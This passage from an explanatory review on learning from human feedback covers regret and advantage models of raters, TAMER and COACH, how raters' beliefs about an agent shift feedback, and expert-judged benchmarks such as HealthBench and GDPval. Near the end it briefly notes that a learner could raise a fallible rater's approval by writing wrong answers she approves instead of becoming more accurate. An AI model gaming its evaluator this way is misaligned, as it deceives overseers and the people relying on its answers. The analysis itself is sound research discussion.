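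In the surgeon example, the important change is that the machine operates instead of her. A learner that has learned the surgeon's values can combine them with the machine's success rates and choose X. If it has learned only her advantages, 0 for Y and −1.3 for X, it will choose Y, and it cannot separate her values from her odds of success.

### Raters who imagine finishing the task themselves

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true where raters have less expertise. A rater who doesn't know what a perfect expert would do next may judge each step by how well things would go if she carried on herself. If her policy is μ, she scores an action by its continuation value Q^μ(s, a), and a reward model fitted to her judgements learns her own advantage A^μ instead of the optimal one.

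What can a learner achieve with A^μ? By definition,

A^μ(sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + γV^μ(sₜ₊₁)] − V^μ(sₜ)

Now let a learner follow any policy π from situation s₀, and add up these advantages along the way, discounting later ones by γ as usual. Each step adds the value of the next situation, and the next step subtracts it again. Everything cancels except the rewards and the value at the start:

E_π[Σ γᵗ A^μ(sₜ, aₜ)] = V^π(s₀) − V^μ(s₀)

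The right side is how much better the learner does than the rater. Suppose the learner is greedy, so it always takes the action with the highest advantage. The rater's advantages average zero over her own choices, so the highest one is never negative. Every term on the left is then at least zero, and the greedy learner does at least as well as the rater from any starting point, a result known as policy improvement.

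But this is only one step of improvement. The greedy learner picks the best next action on the assumption that the rater will take over afterwards, which she never does, and it is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It improves on the rater only where she judges actions better than she chooses them. If she already takes the action she rates highest, the learner copies her. For example, if the surgeon always performs Y and judges operations by her own odds of success, her judgements teach the machine to perform Y, just as her demonstrations would.

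The improvement can stop short, for example, when a programmer rates the work of a coding agent. The agent can patch an old program, which is worth 6, or rewrite it, which is worth 10 if the agent then tests the new program and 2 if it doesn't. The programmer knows that tests matter, but she skips them when she is busy and writes them after only one rewrite in five. Rewriting is therefore worth an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 when she does it herself. She patches half the time and rewrites the other half, so her results average 4.8.

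| Situation | Action | How often she takes it | Value if she carries on | Her advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Patch | 50% | 6 | +1.2 |
| At the start | Rewrite | 50% | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| After a rewrite | Test | 20% | 10 | +6.4 |
| After a rewrite | Skip the tests | 80% | 2 | −1.6 |

A greedy agent trained on her judgements always patches. It scores 6, which is better than her 4.8 but well below the 10 it could have scored. It has also learned to test every rewrite, but this doesn't improve its score because it never rewrites anything.

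A second round of ratings could fix this, depending on what the programmer believes about the agent. If she now judges the first step by what the agent would do next, rewriting is worth 10 and she will prefer it. But if she keeps imagining that she has to finish the job herself, her ratings will stay the same however many rounds she completes.

Another solution is to have the learner maximise the total of A^μ over the whole task. This also maximises the true reward, because V^μ(s₀) in the equation above is the same whatever the learner does. Patching has a total of 1.2, while rewriting and testing has −1.2 + 6.4 = 5.2, so an agent that plans both steps will rewrite the program and test it. Treating the advantage as a reward therefore works better here, although it was unnecessary with the optimal advantage. The advantages have to be accurate, though. If each were 5 too low, patching would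 total −3.8 and rewriting and testing −4.8, so the agent would go back to patching.

Planning ahead does not help in the surgeon's case, because her weakness is in carrying out the operation, and her score for X already includes her own chance of failure. The programmer's weakness is in a later choice, which the agent can make differently.

A learner can also go wrong by assuming that everyone in its data acted optimally. If many rewrites in the data turned out badly because nobody tested them, the learner would attribute the failures to chance and infer that rewriting is risky. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) calls this a likelihood mismatch and argues that a learner needs information about which policy produced each clip.

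### Ratings of whole answers

Most ratings of language models avoid part of this problem because the rater compares two complete answers and doesn't have to imagine how she would have finished them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between models of raters largely disappear when each comparison concerns a single step.

The problem returns when something important happens after the answer ends. Even if a recommendation to perform operation X is a complete answer, the surgeon rating it can't yet see how the patient will recover, so she judges it by her own estimate of the odds. In a conversation, each answer also affects later ones. Suppose a chatbot can either guess what a user wants or ask a question first. A rater who expects the chatbot to handle the user's reply badly will prefer the guess, so the chatbot learns not to ask, even if it would have used the reply well.

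Knox and colleagues point out that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT trained them to maximise the score of each answer separately, as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because rewards should add up over a conversation. It makes sense if the scores are optimal advantages, because choosing the answer with the highest score each time is then optimal. But if raters judge an answer by how they would continue the conversation themselves, the same training improves on what they would do by only one step.

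Developers also rate individual steps of a model's reasoning, where the continuation matters even more. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that a rater's preference between two unfinished solutions can reverse depending on how she imagines they will continue. Automatic labels also depend on the continuation. A common method has a model complete the solution several times from a given step, and scores the step by how often the final answer is right. This score is the continuation value for the model that completes the solution. A step towards an elegant proof will score badly if that model cannot finish the proof, even if the model in training could.

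Kim, Cho and colleagues propose a training method that measures regret as V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the policy that actually produced the text. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method won 55% of comparisons on a test of general helpfulness, after correcting for answer length, and DPO won 33%. On a set of mathematics problems, their method scored 66% and DPO 57%. However, a third method, which doesn't use regret and learns from separate labels of good and bad answers, scored 52% on helpfulness and 67% on mathematics. The gain over DPO is therefore weak evidence that regret is the right way to interpret feedback, especially since language models and answer checks, not people, supplied the preferences.

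## Judgements shaped by beliefs about the agent and its world

A rater who judges an unfinished task may imagine a perfect expert finishing it, as in the regret model, or imagine finishing it herself. She may also think about the actual agent, and then her judgement depends on her beliefs about how capable it is and how its world works. When researchers changed both kinds of belief in experiments, people's feedback changed too, although the goal stayed the same.

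### Training a virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on one side, "do nothing" in the middle, and praise and treats on the other.

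The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed what this meant. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each trainer then watched the dog make the trip three times. On the first two trips the dog behaved as described, but on the third every dog took the long route, whatever feedback it had received. Every trainer therefore saw the same first step from the same place on that trip, and only the dog's record differed.

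If trainers score an action by its advantage over what the dog usually does, their scores should depend on this record. Suppose that walking through the green squares is worth 2, the long route 6 and the shortest permitted route 8. The table compares the resulting advantages with the scores that people gave:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the long route | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
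| Bad | +4 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −2 | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. But the scores don't match the advantages exactly. The alright dog, which keeps taking the long route, is getting no worse, so its advantage is zero, yet it received the lowest average score. The difference between its score and the good dog's was not statistically significant. The trainers knew that a shorter route existed, so they probably judged the dog partly by its improvement and partly by how far it still fell short.

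### TAMER and COACH

Two well-known methods interpret such scores differently. TAMER, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to a 2009 paper by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the score a trainer would give each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. Zhang and colleagues explain that this treats the score as the action's continuation value under a fixed, ideal policy the trainer has in mind. The trainer should then give the same action about the same score regardless of how the learner has been behaving.

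This causes trouble when a trainer becomes less generous as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They also trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it one small reward. The robot responded by moving forward.

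If the robot had predicted a score of 10 for staying and 4 for moving, a reward of 1 would pull the prediction for staying down towards 1, and the robot would move once that prediction fell below 4. The trainer meant the reward as approval, but TAMER used it as evidence that staying was worth less than predicted.

COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, changes the learner's policy directly. Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the policy. After the learner takes action a in situation s and receives feedback f, it changes them by

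Δθ = α · f · ∇log π(a | s)

where α sets the size of the change and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback, however small, makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Zero feedback changes nothing, so the trainer can stop praising a habit without the learner losing it. If the feedback equals the advantage over the learner's current policy, these changes increase the expected reward on average, and the learner converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve.

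To give such feedback exactly, the trainer would have to know the learner's policy, but in practice she has to estimate it by watching. If she misjudges how often the learner currently takes each action, the harm is limited, because the error raises or lowers the scores of all the actions in that situation by the same amount and so doesn't alter the average change to the policy. Misjudging what the learner will do afterwards is more serious, because it can raise the score of one action and lower that of another.

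MacGlashan and colleagues compared both methods with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward to be added up over time. The learner had to cross a 40-square grid while avoiding a row of penalties, and a program supplied three kinds of feedback. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the goal, penalty for bad squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, unless feedback could also affect earlier steps |
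| Fixed score for each action | Performed badly | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage over current policy | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still poor after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, so the comparison cannot show which of them suits people. In a further test with the wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of them. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH is designed for.

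Other trainers may use other strategies. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some people mostly rewarded correct actions, some mostly punished mistakes and some gave little feedback. In another study, researchers changed what silence meant by telling trainers that the agent would take it as approval or as disapproval. COACH changes nothing when the trainer is silent, which also relies on an assumption about the trainer.

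### What the rater expects the agent to do next

The same dependence on beliefs appears in comparisons. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues propose that raters judge a step by how they expect the agent to continue. Let b be the policy that the rater believes the agent will follow. For two actions in the same situation, the model predicts

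P(a₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(Q^b(s, a₂) − Q^b(s, a₁)))

where Q^b is the continuation value if the agent follows b after the action. If the rater believes that the agent is perfect, this gives the same prediction as the regret model. If she believes that it would act as she does, it describes a rater who imagines finishing the task herself.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the model with a choice between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the safe action is worth 0, while the risky action earns 1 if the agent handles the next step correctly and loses 1 if it doesn't. A rater who thinks the agent will handle it correctly with probability q values the risky action at q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so she should prefer it only if q is above 0.5. The model predicts that she prefers it 69% of the time at q = 0.9 and 35% of the time at q = 0.2, even though her goal is the same in both cases. The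 surgeon's recommendation for the machine depended on a similar threshold.

The best behaviour for a perfect agent may be dangerous for an imperfect one, so raters who assume that the agent is perfect may recommend the wrong behaviour. Suppose a short road along a cliff is worth 10 to a driver who stays on it, and a longer inland road is worth 7. If going over the edge is worth −100 and a driver does so on 5% of trips, the cliff road is worth only 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. A rater who assumes perfect driving would still recommend the cliff road. In gridworld simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that it is often suboptimal for raters to assume that the agent will act optimally.

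Raters can also err by underestimating the agent. If they always prefer the inland road, a learner that could master the cliff road with practice may never try it. Raters therefore need to know what the agent will be able to do after training, which may differ a good deal from what they see while giving feedback.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss from a wrong belief. They compare the rater's beliefs with an ideal set of beliefs about the agent. If the two disagree about the value of one action by δ, the learner loses at most

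δ / (1 − γ)

in total reward. To see why, suppose that the rater overvalues one action by δ. She will prefer it to a better action only if the better one is ahead by no more than δ, so each wrong choice loses at most δ. The learner might face the same choice at every step, and the losses would then add up to δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ / (1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9 and a disagreement of 1, the loss is at most 10.

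They then extend the limit to several disagreements by using only the largest one. This works if the disagreements concern different situations, because the learner makes only one choice in each. It can fail if the rater undervalues one action and overvalues another in the same situation.

For example, a delivery robot currently takes the stairs with half of its parcels and the ramp with the other half. The rater underestimates how well it climbs and overestimates how well it handles the ramp:

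| | Stairs | Ramp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value per parcel | 6 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Value the rater expects | 5 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Her errors cancel out on average, so she is right about how much the robot will earn from later parcels if it carries on as before. But she is wrong by 1 about each choice now. Because she prefers the ramp, a robot that follows her advice loses 1.8 on every parcel. If each parcel counts as one step and the discount factor is 0.9, the total loss is 1.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 18. The largest disagreement is 1, so the extended limit would be only 10. In this example, doubling the limit to 20 would cover the loss, since two opposite errors of size δ can make the worse option look better when the true difference is as large as 2δ.

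This problem does not arise if the ideal belief is that the agent will act perfectly. If the rater believes anything less, that can only lower the value she gives an action, so she cannot overvalue one action while undervaluing another. But if the ideal belief is an accurate picture of an imperfect agent, she can easily be too pessimistic about one skill and too optimistic about another.

### Priming people to trust a driver

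Dandekar and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to test whether people's beliefs affect their preferences. They primed one group to believe that the agent was a safe driver and another to believe that it was unsafe, and did not prime a third. They recruited 259 people, kept 146 and analysed 46 in each group.

The group primed with safe driving had different preferences from the group primed with unsafe driving (p = 0.015). If the priming had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 1.5% of such studies. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each group, their scores would be 31 percentage points more likely to differ in the direction of the overall effect than in the opposite direction.

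The group without priming did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The study shows that opposite messages can push people apart, but not how far either message moves them from what they would otherwise have thought. The analysis also used only high-confidence answers. Priming may affect which answers people feel confident about, as well as the answers themselves, so the effect could be different across all the comparisons a company would train on. The researchers also excluded 44% of the people they recruited, which makes it harder to know whom the result describes.

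Expectations also affect how people rate language models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models on three tasks. Beforehand, each person saw a web page that described the model's ability accurately, overstated it or understated it. These descriptions shifted people's ratings, even though everyone had worked with their model before rating it. People rated qualities such as usefulness and intelligence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the descriptions would change a choice between two answers side by side. Still, it suggests that some experience with an agent is not enough to remove the influence of what people heard about it first.

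### Beliefs about how the world works

A rater can know exactly what an agent will do and still be wrong about what will happen. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot searching for treasure on a grid. One clip shows it moving to the left edge, away from the treasure, and another shows it heading towards the treasure. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the second clip, but one who thinks the robot will leave on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure, will prefer the first.

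If the grid doesn't wrap around, a learner that uses the regret model will misinterpret that second rater. It knows that the left edge is a dead end and assumes that she knows it too, so it concludes that she must value being there. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by its bootstrapped return instead:

Σ r(s, a) + V(s_T)

The sum is the reward inside the clip, and V(s_T) is the reward the rater expects to follow from the clip's final state. The learner estimates both r and V from her choices. It can then attribute her preference to a high V at the left edge, and discard V when it plans with its own, correct map.

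They prove that this recovers a reward function with the right preferences, even if the rater's beliefs are false. The theorem covers tasks that never end. It assumes that the rater judges every clip using one consistent set of beliefs about the future, and that the learner knows her preferences between all possible clips, including very short ones. In the surgeon's case, a learner could separate the value of a successful X from her doubts about achieving it only if some of the clips showed the result. If every clip stopped at the first incision, her choices would reveal only her expectations.

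### Planning a path for an elf

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether false beliefs about the world affect several types of feedback in the same way. In their randomised trial, 211 people helped plan a path for Elfie, a character who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Short paths ran along the edges of holes, while longer ones kept away from them.

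Participants saw a map with either grass or ice, then read one of two messages. One message said that the ground was stable and the edges were completely safe. The other said that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. To measure participants' beliefs, the researchers then asked them to rate how likely Elfie was to slip on a path beside the edge. Participants never saw her walk any of the paths, so they couldn't learn from the results.

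Everyone then gave three types of feedback, in random order:

- In the comparison game, they chose between two paths.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a path to change it.
- In the stopping game, they placed obstacles that interrupted a path and made the program plan a new one from there.

For each type, the researchers measured whether the person's feedback favoured paths suited to slippery or to stable ground. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the messages' effect came from the change in belief, multiplying the message's effect on the belief by the relation between the belief and the feedback. On maps with grass, the message about stable ground lowered the perceived risk by 1.326 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.448 standard deviations of extra caution in the feedback. The effect through belief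 was therefore about −1.326 × 0.448 = −0.59.

This effect averaged −0.460 standard deviations over grass and ice (95% confidence interval −0.649 to −0.283). People who came to believe that the ground was stable gave feedback favouring paths closer to the holes, although Elfie's goal had not changed. A learner that knew the ground was stable could misinterpret feedback from someone who thought it was slippery and conclude that she likes long walks.

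The messages' total effect on feedback was about one standard deviation, but the measured belief explains only some 56% of it on grass and 33% on ice. A single question about slipping may have missed part of what people believed, or some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. These percentages may also be biased, because the researchers could randomly assign the messages but not the beliefs. A cautious person may both expect more slips and prefer wider detours, and the researchers could correct for this only through the beliefs and behaviour they had measured before the messages.

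The trial used simple grid maps and blunt messages, whereas a real misconception about traffic or surgery would usually be subtler. Nearly all the participants were students, with an average age of 20. Nobody saw Elfie walk, so the trial also doesn't show how long a false belief would last once people saw evidence against it. Shaheen and colleagues point out that seeing the agent act may not be enough, since a cautious person can keep stopping it before it does what would prove her wrong.

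### Changing the type of feedback

Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference in how strongly beliefs affected the three types of feedback. The effects may still have differed, but the result doesn't support the idea that one type is unaffected. The researchers conclude that switching from comparisons to corrections, for example, would not remove the risk of misleading feedback.

This conclusion applies to feedback on plans. In all three games, people had to predict whether Elfie would slip, so their beliefs had the same opportunity to affect their answers in each. If they had compared two completed journeys, they would have seen whether she fell. Whether switching to another type of feedback helps therefore depends on how much the rater still has to predict. The surgeon would still rely on her estimate of the machine's skill if she stopped it before an operation, corrected its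 plan or compared two plans, but not if she compared two recovered patients.

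## Where judging reaches further than doing

The surgeon can compare two recovered patients without being able to perform either operation. In many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap.

If a rater can judge work much better than she can produce it, her ratings can train a learner to surpass her. A model trained to imitate demonstrators learns only from actions they took, which limits how far it can surpass them, but a rater can judge answers that the learner produced. Suppose a rater writes summaries that she would score 6 out of 10, and the learner's summaries range from 4 to 8. If she can pick out the 8s, training makes them more common, and the learner comes to write better summaries than she does.

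Judging can also be easier than doing for the learner. A neural network may need fewer examples to learn what makes a summary good than to learn how to write one. If so, it would learn more from the same human judgements if it first learned to judge.

### Two routes from the same comparisons

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examine why this might be so. Developers can train a language model on comparisons directly, as DPO does, or first train a reward model on them, as in RLHF. The second route usually produces better language models, although it takes more work and adds no human judgements. The reward model can't contain more information about the raters' preferences than the comparisons did, because processing data cannot add information to it.

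Swamy and colleagues first prove that under ideal conditions both routes end in the same place. Direct training in effect scores an answer ξ by the log of the probability that the policy gives it:

r_π(ξ) = Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, where s is the text so far and a is the next token. Training adjusts the policy until the differences between the answers' scores predict the raters' choices. The longer method first trains a separate reward model r to predict the same choices. The developers then look for the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy, a bonus for varied answers. That policy follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so it writes the answer ξ with probability proportional to exp(r(ξ)).

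Suppose there are only two possible summaries and raters prefer the first 80% of the time. Direct training gives the first summary a probability of 80%. The two log-probabilities then differ by log 4, or 1.39, which predicts an 80% preference. A reward model would learn the same gap of 1.39 between the summaries. The best policy for that reward writes the first summary exp(1.39) = 4 times as often as the second, or 80% of the time.

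The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring rules. The second assumption is close to normal practice, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the language model and replace the last layer with one that outputs a single number.

### Why the longer route won anyway

Swamy and colleagues tested the theorem on writing summaries, one of the first tasks on which models trained on comparisons outperformed human writers. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained language models on people's comparisons of summaries, and raters preferred the models' summaries to the human-written references. Reddit users had written those references to summarize their own posts, so the models were not being compared with experts.

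Swamy and colleagues trained with DPO on both routes, using the same starting model, human comparisons and settings, to make the comparison fair. On the longer route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text and the reward model ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the results.

The longer route had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than direct training, and the difference stayed roughly the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons. A round of the longer route also improved a model already trained directly, without new human data. GPT-4o's preferences don't explain this improvement, because the model also did better on the mathematical objective both routes are supposed to optimise.

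The researchers then considered other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| The model's own new answers are valuable in themselves | The reward model labels them, and it learned only from the old comparisons |
| The longer route keeps the model closer to its starting point | Both routes used the same penalty for moving away |
| Extra examples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the training set with new texts barely raised the win rate |
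| Reward models make better use of varied data | The longer route still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar kinds of answers, which this does not explain |

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that some of these factors may contribute, but their own explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples than complex ones. If a simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, the reward model will learn it quickly. The second stage then needs to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while direct training searches all policies.

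In a maze, for example, a reward model only needs to learn that routes that reach the goal without passing through a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn the best direction to move from every cell.

The same difference separates a reward function from a continuation value. When a language model learns directly from comparisons, the scores it gives to possible next tokens act as continuation values:

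Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(ξ))

The sum runs over every complete answer ξ that could follow once the model has added token a to the text s. The reward scores a finished summary, but Q depends on all the ways an unfinished one could continue. A model trained directly has to learn Q from the comparisons, whereas the longer route uses reinforcement learning to derive it from the reward.

### Removing the gap

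If this explanation is right, the longer route should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is no simpler than producing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks.

In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries. With so little to plan, learning which summaries are good is about as hard as learning to write them. Training a model to judge summaries first improved the win rate here by at most about one percentage point.

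In the other, the summaries were their usual length, but the researchers scored them by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words match a human-written reference summary in the same order. To predict this score for any text, a reward model would have to have learned the reference, and a model that had learned the reference could simply write it out. The longer route brought no improvement here.

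Another round of direct training raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain that result, though it might explain the small gain on two-word summaries. Both tests replaced human preferences with automatic ones, but this doesn't seem to matter, since the longer route had kept its advantage in an earlier test with GPT-4o's preferences. The two tests are therefore fairly good evidence for the explanation, though they involve only one kind of task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger difference on tasks that require longer planning, but they did not test this.

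A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best summary about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Judging summaries therefore seems to be a fairly simple skill for a network. This does not show whether human experts can recognise better work than they can produce.

### Doctors' answers and doctors' standards

For a 2025 test called HealthBench, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. A language model checked which criteria each reply met. In a first round of tests, which used models from September 2024, replies that doctors wrote without help scored lowest, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Yet doctors could improve those models' replies by editing them, so they could see what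 was missing from answers better than their own. By April 2025, the newest models also scored higher than the doctors.

On a later version, HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 when it ran inside a product built for clinicians. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a length-adjusted score of 63.4 for that model.

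Physicians thus set a standard that physicians' own answers often failed to meet. This may be weak evidence of their skill at medicine, because doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages. OpenAI's models have had a lot of practice at it. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies and that their feedback shapes how ChatGPT answers health questions. The models' advantage may come partly from learning from such judgements, although they also learned from many other sources.

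Checking answers against written criteria is also difficult. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper about building medical language models, examines 29,511 physician judgements of whether a HealthBench reply met a criterion. The physicians often disagreed. Individually, they scored 0.672 against their colleagues on macro F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

OpenAI also compared whole replies. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies from people and models. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model from May 2026, higher than the physicians' replies on every criterion, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI doesn't report how much the ratings differed.

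### Professionals' work judged blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made similar comparisons for 44 occupations, from lawyers to film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work and the finished product for each, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared that product with a model's attempt without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. For newer models, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

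The study also gives an idea of how much easier judging is than doing. On average, a professional took seven hours to do a task, while a grader took more than an hour to make each comparison.

Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had a correct verdict and graders made independent mistakes, this would mean each was right about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time. But graders who share a bias will agree more often without being more accurate.

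One possible shared bias is a liking for polished documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons for plain text, 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. Good formatting may have swayed the graders. But Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so the model may have been worse at that work. The blinding was also imperfect, because xAI's model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

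These studies show that experts often prefer a model's work to that of other experts. They are weaker evidence that a person can recognize work better than she could produce, because the graders were judging other people's work rather than their own. A grader who preferred the model's report to a colleague's might have been able to write a better one than either. Stronger evidence would come from having each professional do the task first and then compare her own work with a model's, both unlabelled.

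### When demonstrations did nearly all the work

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found almost no benefit from evaluation once a learner had good demonstrations. They wrote a program that generates faulty set-ups for training AI models. The learner, a language model with 3 billion parameters, had to name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A second program checked each part of the answer and scored the whole between 0 and 1, with partial credit.

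Some learners trained on 1,200 demonstrations by behavioural cloning, which developers of language models call supervised fine-tuning. Others trained by reinforcement learning, with the checker's score as the reward, and one group did both:

| Training | Hard tasks | New variants of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
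| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Before the main run, Sagtani and Garg specified the task types on which they would measure the gain from reinforcement learning. On a 100-point scale, reinforcement learning added 0.22 points on the hard versions of these tasks (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 on the new variants (0.02 to 0.68). The demonstrations alone had added more than 50 points to the overall score.

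The learner was still 17 points short of a perfect score on the hard tasks, but most of its remaining errors seemed to be systematic. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks where it fell short, it earned the same score on all three attempts. Identical scores matter because the algorithm learns by comparing eight attempts at a task with their average. If six attempts score 0.75 and two score 1, the average is 0.8125, and training reinforces the two above it. If all eight score 0.75, none is above average and the learner has nothing to learn from. Sagtani and Garg offer this as a likely explanation but have not proved it.

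The researchers used one small model, one algorithm and only 60 training steps, and they note that longer training could change the result. More importantly, the demonstrations were perfect, because the program that generated the tasks also supplied the answers. The demonstrator had no limits for the learner to overcome, and the checker added no information that the demonstrations lacked. The study is good evidence that developers should begin with demonstrations if they can get excellent ones. It is much weaker evidence about people like the surgeon, whose demonstrations are systematically worse than what she wants.

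### When judging should teach more

Judging has an advantage over doing only when the rater can check the result. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 junior accountants simplified, well-defined tasks for Mercor, a company that sells AI training data. They scored 37% on average, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. A learner that copied the accountants' answers would also score about 37%, but anyone with the correct figures could recognise a perfect answer. Without them, an accountant who made a mistake in her own work might well miss the same mistake in the learner's.

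The standard should also be simpler than the skill. "The patient recovered without complications" is much simpler than the hand movements of the operation, so a learner can acquire it from far fewer examples. The advantage shrinks if the standard is as complicated as the work, as in the ROUGE-L test, or if there is enough data to teach the skill directly. Swamy and colleagues expect learning the standard and learning the skill directly to give the same result with unlimited comparisons.

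Finally, the learner has to produce some better answers for the rater to reward. Suppose a surgeon prefers X to Y but performs X only 21% of the time. A surgical machine begins as a clone of her, and she rates its results in groups of eight. About 85% of the groups will contain at least one X, so her ratings can soon teach the machine to prefer it. If the clone performs X only once in a thousand operations, fewer than 1% of the groups will contain one. And if its developers have set the temperature near zero to remove her apparent mistakes, it will perform only Y, and she will never have the chance to rate X above Y.

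## Where judging stops at the rater's own ability

A surgeon who examines a patient after an operation may miss a small leak that will cause trouble in a month. She may mark down a technique because nobody she trained with would use it. She may also grade a machine's diagnosis against her own incorrect one. In all three cases her verdict depends on her skill and training, even though she is judging the work rather than doing it.

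How much harm this does depends on whether her mistakes are random or lean in one direction. Suppose a rater approves correct answers with probability h and wrong ones with probability f. If a share p of the learner's answers is correct, she approves a share

p · h + (1 − p) · f

A tired rater who overlooks things at random might approve 80% of correct answers (h = 0.8) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3). If half the answers are correct, she approves 55% of them. Raising accuracy to 70% would raise her approval to 65%, so training still rewards accuracy, though more weakly than it would with a perfect judge. But the learner could also reach 65% with no gain in accuracy, by writing wrong answers that she approves half the time. If she cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones, h equals f and greater accuracy does not raise her approval.

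### Errors the rater cannot find

Checking a long derivation can take almost as much skill as producing it, so the generation-verification gap nearly closes. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) notes that experts often had to work through a problem in detail themselves before they could spot a logical error in a model's solution.

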